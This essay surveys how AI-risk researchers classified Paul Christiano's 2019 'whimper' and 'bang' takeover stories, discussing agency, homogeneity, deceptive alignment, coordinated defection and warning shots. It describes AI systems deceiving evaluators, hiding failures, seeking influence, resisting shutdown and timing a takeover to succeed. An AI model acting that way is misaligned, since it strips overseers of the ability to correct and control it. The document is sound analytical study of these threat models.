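# How later AI takeover taxonomies classified the 2019 "whimper" and "bang" failure stories

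## The two failure stories of 2019 and the terms used to classify them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Paul Christiano, who researched AI alignment at OpenAI, told two stories of how AI could go wrong in *What failure looks like*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. In Part I, "going out with a whimper", AIs pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people want, and human control fades with no clear turning point. In Part II, "going out with a bang", AIs that seek influence behave well until a shock lets many of them defect or fail together. Christiano thought failure would probably not follow the more familiar story, in which a laboratory builds a single machine that becomes far more intelligent than its makers almost overnight and seizes control of a world that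 otherwise looks much like the present.

Later writers on AI risk classified the two stories by speed, the number of AIs involved, the kind of misalignment and several other properties. Some of them call the whimper story WFLL 1 and the bang story WFLL 2. Much of the classification depends on details of Christiano's fairly short post and on his comments below it.

Both stories describe what happens if people fail at intent alignment. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained intent alignment as the property that an AI is trying to do what its users want it to do. In the comments under the 2019 post, he said his median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

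### The whimper

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many kinds of persuasion and repeat whatever works, or model Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead to his vote. These methods suit any goal with a quick, measurable result. They don't help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement can answer that question. Christiano lists other pairs of easily measured and harder-to-measure goals: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, raising reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing effective control over resources. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search enormous spaces of possible strategies, and that it adds to existing institutional pressures to favour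 measurable goals.

In a comment on the post, Tobias Baumann objected that human organisations have always optimised for what is easy to measure, and asked why powerful AI should make this worse. Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to techniques that try many things and do more of what works, and that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, which need not be a general feature of AI. The whimper story therefore relies on a claim about a particular family of methods, and might not apply to a different kind of AI.

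As these methods spread, the proxies stop matching what they were meant to measure. Corporations pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers, but eventually earn it mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Investors who try to use their gains to change the world are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Police forces reduce complaints and increase the reported sense of security by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Legislation eventually makes it harder for people to perceive the problems it was supposed to address.

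For a while people cope by noticing the abuses, improving the measures and adding ad hoc restrictions. Christiano gave Filan a more concrete version of this stage, in which an AI is like an employee who cares only about its performance review. It fools its evaluator about what happened this week and gets a good score. The evaluator finds out the week after and starts scoring over a month. That fix works, and so does the next one, which lengthens the period again. Every observed failure has a good remedy, so the remaining danger always comes from failures that take longer to play out or are more elaborate than any seen so far. In the 2019 version, the repair work eventually grows too complex for human reasoning, so it too needs trial and error and its own measurable objective. By the end, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" collectively oppose any large attempt to fix things.

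Nobody can point to the moment when this went wrong. Many people vaguely sense that something has, and there may be populist reform movements, but they are mostly misdirected. A state that tries to slow the process falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree, reasonably, because people really are getting richer for a time, and the forces taking control from humans resemble corporate lobbying or the ordinary failure of agents to serve their principals. Human values end up as one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

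Two commenters on the post doubted this middle ground. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it might just describe current events, while Carl Shulman thought it was unstable. Shulman argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and reverse the damage, but that if they had lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly all control. His objection is harder to answer, and Christiano partly conceded it, since he also expected the situation to get worse quickly once humans could no longer steer.

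### The bang

The second story starts from a different worry about training, that it could select for influence-seeking. Some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence, and they come to dominate the system they live in unless something competes with them or suppresses them. Machine learning generates huge numbers of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. Christiano argues that once the candidates understand the world in detail, any that seek influence will also score well, because performing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. Asked about this step years later, he gave the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. Such a policy could reason that it should do well in training in order to get paperclips, and so training selects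 it. Nobody has to specify a goal that calls for influence. He was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises through selection, with randomness at the lowest level.

Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason to worry is that a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. More reassuringly, training modifies successful policies gradually, so it might reach policies that do roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to earn a good score. But if those policies still understand the intended goal imperfectly at that point, a little more influence-seeking would improve their score just as well as a little more understanding would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that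 it would appear almost all the time even with a concerted effort to prevent it.

Once present, such systems are hard to remove. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Suppressing such systems requires information they lack. If the AIs are more sophisticated than humans, suppression must also be automated, which exposes the suppressor to the same selection pressure.

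Early on, influence-seekers make themselves useful by providing services that earn money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice so that people will consult them more. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to resist being shut down. People understand the general danger but cannot tell how large it is, and they may not respond until a clear warning shot, an accident that reveals the problem while there is still time to act. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that could serve as this warning.

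Christiano describes a point at which society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together. An influence-seeking system then gains more by positioning itself for the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate. The break probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery first becomes impossible and when local shocks are already occurring. A few systems fail and enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and frightened people make it worse. Christiano says this differs from an ordinary accident or conflict because it leaves behind "a bunch of powerful influence-seeking systems" too sophisticated to get rid of.

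In the comments, Richard Ngo questioned the turn in this story. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He added that the world may already be unable to survive every head of government launching a coup at once, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai answered that correlated defections can happen without strong coordination, and cited the Chinese warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time. Ngo later reread the passage, found it too vague to distinguish a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one, and came to think the scenario less likely. The passage is vague, and this matters for classification because anyone who wants to say how alike the AIs are, or how well they cooperate, has to fill in what Christiano left open.

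### The terms of classification

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI capabilities grow. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Tom Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Such progress would be gradual but very fast. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes humans obsolete. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher far more worried about sudden jumps, might put that gap at a month. None of these figures measures how suddenly humans would lose control, which could happen in an afternoon even after five years of steady AI progress.

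*Polarity* refers to how many AI systems take control. In a unipolar takeover one system does, such as a single laboratory's model; in a multipolar takeover many do, such as the separate systems that run banks, ministries and factories. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls a risk multi-agent when the harm arises from interactions between agents and nobody can trace it to a single one. This is stricter than requiring several AIs to be in charge at the end. Chin also treats polarity separately from whether control is lost suddenly or gradually.

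The largest possible lead, called a *decisive strategic advantage*, is big enough for its holder to defeat all opposition. An AI would have this advantage if it could disable every army and every rival system before any of them responded.

*Agency* is the degree to which an AI has large-scale aims and can plan and act over long periods to reach them. A spam filter has almost none, while a system that steers a company towards market dominance for ten years, borrowing and lobbying along the way, has a great deal. Results alone don't show that a system has agency. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the related point about optimisation that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

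*Homogeneity* is how similar the deployed AIs are in training method, data or alignment. A thousand copies of one model, even doing different jobs, are much more homogeneous than systems that rival states build separately from different data.

The last pair of terms comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who published three months after Christiano. Training scores a system against some objective. *Outer misalignment* is a gap between that objective and what the programmers intended. For example, they might reward a police system for fewer reported crimes, and it might frighten witnesses into silence. *Inner misalignment* is a gap between the training objective and the goal the system acquires. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something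 red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. Their definition of inner misalignment strictly covers only learned systems that themselves search for ways to satisfy an internal objective, but later authors have often used the term more loosely.

The vocabulary fits the bang story partly because both draw on the idea of "optimization daemons", an older name for unwanted optimisers that arise inside a training process. Christiano had labelled Part II an instance of optimization daemons, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they hoped to replace that framework.

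### Where Christiano blurs his own division

Several passages complicate the obvious classification, in which the whimper is slow and outer-misaligned and the bang is sudden and inner-misaligned.

Christiano envisions "reasonably broad deployment of AI", which he says becomes less likely the faster things go. Both stories therefore involve many AIs because of the takeoff speed he assumes. If takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotyped picture of a single system that surprises its creators, but the basic problems would be essentially the same and would occur "within an AI lab rather than across the world". Influence-seeking worries him whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. The label "multipolar" therefore fits the stories as he told them, but the same underlying mechanism would also operate in a unipolar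 version.

He also does not commit himself to slow progress. He writes, "I'm scared even if we have several years", meaning that the danger would persist even in that case. He calls fast takeoff a risk factor, and in the comments he grouped a rapid jump in capability with other complications that would change the details but not the outline.

The whimper may not be slow in calendar time either. When Shulman pressed him, Christiano agreed that Part I was misleading on this. It covers the last period in which people could still have acted, which "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and a robot takeover might follow after about a year. He considered the closing sentence of Part I, about humanity spreading through the stars, the most misleading. The story is still gradual in the sense that it has no turning point, but the whole episode could fit into a year or two.

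The two stories can also occur in the same future, first the whimper and then the bang, with some overlap. Christiano writes that influence-seekers can cause a "rapid phase transition from the world described in Part I" to a much worse one, and the early world of Part II still has Part I's problems. A scheme that treats the stories as mutually exclusive therefore needs a rule for classifying futures that contain both.

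Discussing the early failures of the bang story, Christiano writes that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. This is very nearly the distinction between outer and inner misalignment. For example, an automated corporation that takes the money and runs may be maximising profit in a way its owners failed to rule out, or it may never have been pursuing profit, and the two look alike from outside. In a later clarification, which a commenter quotes under the post, he counts catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a subset, or perhaps a framing, of misaligned power-seeking, and calls power-seeking the main way the problem becomes permanent.

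Christiano writes less about agency and homogeneity in the post. The bang story depends on policies that understand the world and adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals, which is agency by any definition. The whimper story involves only those millions of optimisers with simple goals, and Christiano doesn't say how far ahead each of them plans. He doesn't discuss how alike the AIs are. He comes closest when he uses the word "correlated", but the correlation he describes spreads through a common shock.

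The bang story can also happen without any overt catastrophe. In one version Christiano describes, military leaders issue an order and find it ignored, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem. He writes that similar "bloodless revolutions" are possible if influence-seekers operate legally or through manipulation and deception. Manipulation is also how humans lose control in the whimper story. A taxonomy that identifies the bang by visible destruction will misclassify these cases, and one that identifies it by the AIs' motives has to distinguish it from the whimper even when the events could be nearly indistinguishable.

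## Agency: whether the whimper story is about agents

A taxonomy can distinguish the two stories by the AIs' motives only if the AIs in both have motives. Between 2019 and early 2021, several readers of *What failure looks like* thought the AIs in the whimper story had no real motives. They pictured narrow tools, each good at one measurable task, that together push society toward an outcome nobody chose. Other readers pictured AIs that planned in pursuit of the wrong goals.

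Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, described the tool version of the whimper story in 2019. He imagined learning systems that people had checked and then trusted with a job, such as running a city's traffic lights. A system with the goal of minimising traffic jams might send drivers round in circles, because moving cars don't count as a jam. It wouldn't hack the lights in the next city, because it doesn't search over actions like that. Hobson thought people would catch and patch most tricks of this kind, and he expected the remaining mismatch to be no worse than that of modern capitalism, so on his reading the whimper is barely a catastrophe.

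### Robot armies

Carl Shulman complained that the post's phrasing hid the military force these AIs would have. He wrote that by the end of either story, any effective army would be robotic. AIs with bad proxy goals or a tendency to seek influence would therefore control the means of coercion, and people could not fight back even if united. He cited the journalist Dylan Matthews as a misled reader. Matthews wrote in Vox that humans become irrelevant in the first scenario, "as we become agents of machines we created", and he took influence-seeking to mean skill at influencing people. Christiano agreed that this reading of influence-seeking was a mistake. He had meant control of the military as a central example of influence.

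Christiano thought armies mattered in the bang story, but doubted that they were a short-term concern in the whimper story, where the only problem is specifying goals. He argued that developers could probably build a system that takes whatever actions it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. Such a system would avoid killing people. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for humans to understand. He added that inner misalignment was the only reason people should worry about their AI killing everyone.

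Shulman replied by citing Christiano's own earlier writing, in which an AI meant to produce good-looking video tampers with the camera. Christiano answered that he was describing the most likely failures, in which he expected people to have solved enough of the problem to avoid overt sabotage for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve steps that a weaker AI could recognise and score badly.

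Neither of them was describing a system like Hobson's traffic lights. An AI that would subvert a camera if nothing checked it must be able to model the camera and the people watching. On Christiano's account, the whimper is peaceful because training penalises visible violence, but the AI could still do a great deal of planning. He didn't explain it that way in 2019, though, and readers could easily assume that a peaceful AI was passive.

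In July 2020 Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, published a summary of the post and its comments. He renamed the whimper "failure by loss of control" and the bang "failure by enemy action". He explained that the AIs in the bang take clearly adversarial action to gain control, while those in the whimper are only trying to do their jobs very well. He presented agents as the specific subject of the bang story.

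Some commenters disliked the label "enemy action" because it suggested malicious people misusing AI, whereas Christiano was worried about developers accidentally training AIs with the wrong goals. One added that such an AI wouldn't hate people, who would merely be in its way, and preferred Christiano's own term, "influence-seeking". Pace defended the label by citing Christiano's examples of corrupt bureaucrats and a corporation that takes the money and runs, in which agency seemed to him central. Elsewhere in the thread, he conceded that the label was very confusing. These objections were all about the bang. Pace's account of the whimper, in which the AIs merely do their jobs, still fit the view that it contained no agents.

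### How the whimper could become permanent

If the AIs are only tools, people should be able to switch them off once the damage becomes clear. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asked why they wouldn't. He took the whimper story to be one in which AIs don't directly cause human extinction, so it would count as an existential catastrophe only if the bad state of affairs became permanent, which the original post says little about. Clarke assumed that AIs already run a very large part of the economy and proposed five mechanisms that could lock in the bad state.

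The first is short-term incentives combined with a collective action problem. Clarke's example is a police department that relies on a cheap predictive algorithm with a racial bias. If a chief gave it up, reported crime would probably rise and hurt the chief's career, so each department keeps the algorithm even if all would be better off without it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, doubted the example. He wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, choose more crime with only human bias over less crime with algorithmic bias. Clarke accepted the point but replied that using such an algorithm today might entrench it or set a precedent for more capable and more harmful ones.

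The second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the AIs will lobby against restrictions on them. The third, already part of Christiano's story, is ambiguity about whether things are going badly. Clarke adds that defenders of the system can cite rising measurements, because the AIs optimise them, while critics have no evidence as concrete.

These three mechanisms delay a response, while the fourth, dependency and deskilling, makes one very difficult. Clarke compares the situation to learning that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would try to modify the grid and refute the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity. A society whose doctors and lawyers are AIs would also close most of its medical and law schools, so nobody would be trained to take the jobs back.

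The fifth mechanism is opposition from the AIs, and its extent depends on their agency. Clarke imagines a police AI that tries to minimise complaints before the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't pay for an advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because the campaign would take too long to help. A more general AI could divide people's attention between issues, cut funding for research on better AI, or undermine the leaders of the opposition. Clarke thought humanity's prospects were better with narrow AIs. In 2020, he treated the level of agency in the whimper story as an open question that greatly affected the outcome.

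Clarke's historical precedents don't settle whether the whimper story is about agents. Farming may have made life worse on average for thousands of years, but farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations they could no longer feed themselves any other way. Nobody had to plan that result. The colonisation of New Zealand is different, and Clarke considered it a fairly close analogy to the whimper. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and tribes with guns devastated tribes without them, so each tribe had reason to sell land. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, and in 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were established, they turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war,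 and by 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future.

The last stage of that history depended on people who had aims of their own and could pursue them for decades, so the analogy works best if the AIs in the whimper story can do the same. Shah thought it quite close to how he would expect this kind of failure to happen. He expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition, and thought the other three mechanisms were relevant but less important. People can depend on something that has no agency, such as electricity, but opposition strong enough to defeat a determined reform movement requires a lot of agency.

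Vanessa Kosoy argued that narrow tools wouldn't stay dominant, because long-term planning on open-ended problems brings large economic, political or military gains. In her view, each actor therefore has an incentive to deploy a general planner, even though these planners would eventually destroy everything people value.

### Ngo's reading and Christiano's reply

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (January 2021), Richard Ngo counted the whimper among the risks that don't depend on agents more capable than humans. He had already written about the "second species" argument, which holds that humans could lose control of their future to such agents. In his reading of the whimper, competitive pressure would lead people to use narrow AIs trained on easily measured metrics, until the accumulated harm became catastrophic.

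He had a good textual reason for this reading. Christiano doesn't mention systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to specific goals until Part II, after the whimper story ends. Part I refers to reasoning "honed by trial-and-error", which seems to describe systems without such understanding.

Ngo then argued that the story didn't work on these terms. He asked how anyone would train a narrow AI to tell whether a certain kind of extortion will lead to an arrest several months later, and how a police AI would stop surveys and studies from revealing its failures. If it deliberately planned to suppress them and overcame people's objections, he thought it would look much more like a misaligned general agent than a narrow system optimising a metric. But more general AIs should also be easier to train towards vague goals, just as people can follow vague instructions,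 so Christiano would have to explain why an AI flexible enough to be dangerous couldn't learn what people want. If the answer was that it would learn the wrong goal and then deceive people, the whimper story was the same as the second species argument.

His other doubts were mostly about the pressure to hand over power. The biggest technology companies hold enormous cash reserves and don't have to take every advantage to survive. Governments already regulate finance and healthcare to prevent much smaller risks. And millions of optimisers with different simple goals might mostly cancel one another out. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming any increase in competition. The widening advantage of measurable goals would be enough, because firms, governments and people who pursue them would come to control a growing share of resources.

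Christiano said he hadn't meant to distinguish the stories by agency: "I don't think I said anything about narrowness or agency." Ngo asked whether the AIs in the first story also understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. Christiano said yes, and explained that the humans are the ones using trial and error. The AI understands what it is doing, but its developers don't, so they can only try different systems and keep those whose results look good. This lets them select for good measurements but not for goals that nobody can measure.

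Ngo gave Facebook's newsfeed as a counterexample, saying it steers the future towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano replied that it does so roughly as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. If the newsfeed chose its actions for their long-term effect on polarisation, he would say it was steering the future, and he assumed Ngo would then call it an agent. He was willing to accept that reasoning without agency isn't concerning, provided that "agentic" covers everything that steers the future. He had no strong view on how to define agency and said his post didn't rely on a definition.

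Ngo questioned whether training on short tasks would produce an AI that pursues measurable goals for years, since reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. He thought an AI would more plausibly learn a general motive to follow instructions and carry that over to long tasks. Christiano listed several ways an AI could go from planning over 100 days to planning over 10,000, such as chaining short-term predictions together, or gathering money and other flexible forms of influence first and deciding later how to use them. He also thought that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" was a natural version of following instructions. An AI with that motive could do well in every test and still deceive its overseers when deception earned a better rating.

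Ngo answered that society would examine deployed AIs far more thoroughly than developers examine any single training example, perhaps with whole academic disciplines studying them for years. An AI that had learned to please its trainers wouldn't automatically fool those investigators. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of evaluation, because developers would train AIs to do well on the later one. Neither had much evidence about how motives carry over from short tasks to long ones. Christiano called some of the main questions "pretty wide open", and Ngo thought the discussion relied heavily on the idea of a natural generalisation, which hadn't been properly explored.

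By the end Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument, though he still disagreed about how likely this kind of generalisation was. He added a note to the post saying he no longer fully endorsed the section, and removed it from the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. Clarke also changed his mind, writing in a comment under Pace's summary that he and Ngo had both misread Part I. He said the AIs in the two stories differ in how the goals from training generalise, not in narrowness or agency. In his revised reading, the AIs in the whimper learn to produce high scores instead of helping people get what they want, while those in the bang learn to seek influence.

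### What follows for classification

The 2019 text gives some support to both readings. The order in which Christiano introduces his systems supports the tool reading, as does his comparison of the loss of control to ordinary forces such as corporate lobbying. His phrase "implicit long-term purposes" also supports it, since a purpose that is only implicit might belong to the whole economy and to no particular AI. But in the same sentence AI systems pursue those purposes, which Christiano compares with the purposes of shareholders and corrupt officials, who certainly plan. His opening example involves predicting Bob's behaviour and searching for actions that will change it, and his police systems hide information and coerce citizens. Most of the harms in Part I require something that can anticipate how people will respond, as Ngo's own objection showed, so the agent reading fits better even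 without Christiano's later explanation.

Clarke's correction is slightly stronger than what Christiano said. Christiano called agency mostly orthogonal to his point, which allows some difference in agency between the stories, while Clarke wrote that there was none. This hardly matters for classification. Both stories require AIs that can pursue large aims over long periods, so agency can't distinguish them, and the taxonomy Clarke co-wrote later in 2021 treats it as constant. "Agency" has a different meaning in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, where the economist Robin Hanson compares Christiano's fears with the problems of paying someone to act on one's behalf.

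The AIs in the two stories start with different goals, but the difference may not last. Christiano told Ngo that an AI which generalises narrowly from its training evaluations could, in the limit, maximise influence, at which point the whimper story "continuously fades into scenario 2", the bang. He also thought the whimper might become abrupt when people tried to replace the AIs, unless they were too disorganised to put up a fight.

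Hobson's traffic lights belong in a different category. Later writers have described gradual losses of control that need no agents, and a taxonomy can include these, but it shouldn't count Christiano's whimper among them. The distinction matters in practice because a system that plans only to the end of the day, like Clarke's police AI, can't organise resistance to a reform that takes years.

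## Homogeneity: how alike the AIs are in the bang story

In the bang story many AIs turn against people at about the same time, but Christiano doesn't say how similar they are. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued in December 2020 that the similarity between AIs, which he called homogeneity, deserved more attention. Other researchers had mostly debated how fast and how smoothly AI capabilities would grow. Hubinger agreed that speed mattered, but thought it mattered less than many other differences between scenarios.

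AIs could be homogeneous even in a world that changes slowly and has many competing AI users. Hubinger found it quite plausible that many organisations would use gradually improving AIs with basically the same structure and alignment. Conversely, one organisation could produce many different AIs.

### Why the AIs might be alike

Hubinger based his main argument on the expectation that training the first advanced AI would take far more computing power than running it, so its owner could run many copies. Adapting a copy to a new job would also be much cheaper than training another AI from scratch. To avoid the cost of training their own, most other organisations would buy or license a copy. Some would refuse, such as a state that doesn't want its security to depend on a rival's AI, but even they would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be so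 expensive.

He also expected the similarity to last, because developers would use their first advanced AI to help build the next one, which would probably end up with similar alignment. Eventually less cautious groups could afford their own version of the first AI, but by then the leading AIs would be so far ahead that the newcomers probably couldn't threaten humanity.

Commenters looked to other technologies to judge how alike the AIs would be. One pointed out that rival air forces in the Second World War flew very similar fighters, even though there are many ways to build a flying machine. Another replied that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different bomb designs at once because nobody knew which would work better. A third thought the answer depended on how broad a category one considered, because vehicles in general vary much more than fighter planes do. On that view, AIs competing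 for the same job would be similar, but a world of specialised AIs could contain very different ones.

### Alike in what respect

Rohin Shah's first objection was that "homogeneous" means little until someone specifies what is similar. He expected AIs to share algorithms but not the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular task. He thought alignment depended a lot on fine-tuning, so similar algorithms wouldn't guarantee similar alignment. He still expected AIs to end up similarly aligned, because people would work to make all of them safe.

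Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a model is general enough to do every task. After that, fine-tuning just determines which task the model does. He didn't expect it to change whether the model tries to do what people ask or cares about something else. Shah asked whether that was true of GPT-3, the leading language model at the time. Hubinger said the argument applied to AIs that had become fairly coherent optimisers with objectives of their own, though he was quite uncertain about this. Shah doubted that AIs would become optimisers of that kind, so they disagreed about fine-tuning partly because they disagreed about what future AIs would be like.

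Another commenter expected the same learning algorithms to produce quite different trained models. Someone else asked whether a second developer might skip the alignment work if the AI could do its job without it. Hubinger thought that every developer would want an aligned AI and that copying the previous developer's approach would be the easiest and safest way to get one.

This question is harder for the bang story because its AIs are already misaligned, and equally misaligned AIs can have different goals. Shah asked why their goals should match, and another commenter thought inner misalignment would probably produce random goals, which separate AIs would be unlikely to share. Hubinger disagreed. He thought training would consistently favour goals that are simpler or faster to compute than the intended one, so repeated runs of the same process would usually produce similar wrong goals. Copying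 or fine-tuning an existing AI would also preserve its goals, and a deceptive AI could pass its goals on to any successor it helped build. Nobody in the discussion had direct evidence, because the AIs in question didn't yet exist.

### What Hubinger concluded from similarity

If all advanced AIs have roughly the same alignment, aligned and misaligned ones will rarely coexist. Hubinger therefore thought it unlikely that people with aligned AIs would lose to a coalition of misaligned ones. He also thought AIs with nearly the same structure would cooperate easily, making disasters caused by failed bargaining between them less likely.

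Shah thought this argument would also wrongly imply that humans don't fight one another, since they are structurally very similar. Even identical AIs could conflict if their preferences were indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that each want "my own survival" have the same preference in one sense, but may have to compete for the means to satisfy it. Hubinger accepted that AIs would have some indexical preferences, but he was mainly worried about bargaining between humans and misaligned AIs, and thought homogeneity would mostly prevent such bargaining. Another commenter pointed out that similar AIs might find it easier to verify one another's threats as well as their promises.

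Influence-seeking in the bang story can easily be indexical, meaning that each AI wants influence for itself and so has a reason to compete even with its own copy. Christiano's account allows for this, because his AIs don't have to share the influence they gain or even agree on a plan. Each one only has to expect a better position after the crisis if it stops cooperating with people.

Hubinger also concluded that the alignment of the first advanced AI would be critical. People usually associate this worry with a very fast takeoff, which leaves no time to correct a mistake. Hubinger argued that homogeneity creates the same problem at any speed, because later AIs inherit the first one's flaws. Shah answered that if people can learn from and correct mistakes, alignment shouldn't stay the same over time. Hubinger replied that organisations often copy methods with known safety problems, and that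 deceptive AIs might not reveal the problem in time.

### Joint defection and the cascade

In his conclusion about warning shots, Hubinger was concerned with deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. If developers miss the deception in the first advanced AI, they will deploy many similar deceivers, which can coordinate, defect at the same moment and make sure people can't recover. His example of such a defection was the "cascading failures" in Christiano's bang story.

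Hubinger's example matches the outcome of Christiano's bang story better than its mechanism. In Christiano's cascade, each failure helps to cause the next, so the AIs don't have to coordinate, whereas Hubinger's AIs choose together when to act. Hubinger's version is one way the bang could happen, but it assumes more similarity and coordination than Christiano specified.

A small calculation shows why similarity matters even without coordination. Suppose ten AIs run a country's essential services, and each has a 10% chance of failing during a crisis. The country can recover if up to five fail, but not if six or more do. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unrecoverable failure is

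$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k}\approx 0.00015,$$

or about 1 in 6,800. Now suppose the AIs share a flaw that the crisis has a 5% chance of triggering, and that all ten fail if it does. To keep each AI's total risk at 10%, its chance of failing when the flaw isn't triggered has to fall to about 5.3%. The chance of an unrecoverable failure is now about 1 in 20, which is 340 times higher, although no individual AI has become less reliable.

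| Relationship between the ten AIs | None fail | One to five fail | Six or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 34.9% | 65.1% | 0.015% |
| Half of each AI's risk comes from a shared flaw | 55.3% | 39.7% | 5.0% |
| Identical copies in identical conditions | 90% | 0% | 10% |

In every row, an average of one AI fails. But as the AIs become more alike, small failures that people could learn from become rarer, and unrecoverable ones become more common. This supports part of Hubinger's conclusion without assuming that the AIs communicate or plan.

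But a cascade can also spread because AIs differ. In a group of ten AIs, the most fragile might fail when a disturbance reaches size 1, the next at size 2, and so on up to 10. If each failure adds 1 to the disturbance, a shock of size 1 brings down all ten in turn. If every AI instead fails at size 5, the same shock causes no failures. Christiano's description of failures spreading from a few systems to many looks more like the first case. The bang therefore needs correlated failures, but similarity between AIs is only one possible source of that correlation.

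The early part of the story also suggests some variety among the AIs. Christiano expects an occasional influence-seeker to fail visibly before the crisis, for example when an automated corporation runs off with the money. Perfect copies in the same situation would all fail at the same time, but real copies would have different jobs and see different information, so occasional failures don't rule out a high degree of homogeneity. Hubinger also recalled Christiano saying in conversation that he expected AIs to be relatively homogeneous, and Hubinger thought they had been discussing alignment. This second-hand account suggests that Christiano wouldn't have objected to a fairly homogeneous reading of his story.

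### Does a missing warning shot require a sudden jump?

Shah thought Hubinger had assumed a discontinuity without noticing it. To defect with no warning, the AIs as a group would have to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated betrayal. Shah argued that the usual reasons for expecting a single AI to improve gradually apply equally to a group of AIs. If the group improves gradually, people should see clumsy attempts at deception before any succeed.

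Hubinger replied that he was relying on coordination and didn't need a jump. A deceptive AI might act too early if it feared that a rival would move first or that its developers would replace it with an AI that had different goals. It can wait if the rivals and the replacement share its goals.

Shah then listed several ways a warning could still arise. An AI too incompetent to be called aligned or misaligned could do something that showed what a more capable version would do. An AI could also try to deceive people and get caught, or gamble on a poor plan because it was about to be replaced. A human researcher or another AI could expose it. Shah thought exposure by another AI was the only one of these that homogeneity clearly made less likely. Hubinger thought homogeneity also made bungled deception and desperate gambles less likely, and he didn't count a researcher's demonstration as a warning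 shot.

Daniel Kokotajlo defended Hubinger by separating three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve smoothly. If AIs get good at deception and at judging their own chances before they are able to take over, they won't try until they expect to win, so the first attempt may well succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, where the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown steadily, because the crew keep quiet until enough of them are ready.

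Shah accepted that people might never see a failed attempt at world takeover, but he didn't think this mattered much. He expected smaller deceptions first, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money. Kokotajlo answered that the company would probably shut such an AI down, so a capable AI would have reason to hold back. Shah pointed out that humans also face punishment, yet they deceive one another long before any of them could take over the world.

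Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo distinguished strong warning shots, such as a failed takeover attempt, from weak ones, which he thought would make institutions only moderately more careful. Shah would count deception discovered in a laboratory if it could persuade experts. Hubinger would count a case only if a deployed model caused obvious harm in the real world. He compared the difference to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory versus having Chernobyl happen.

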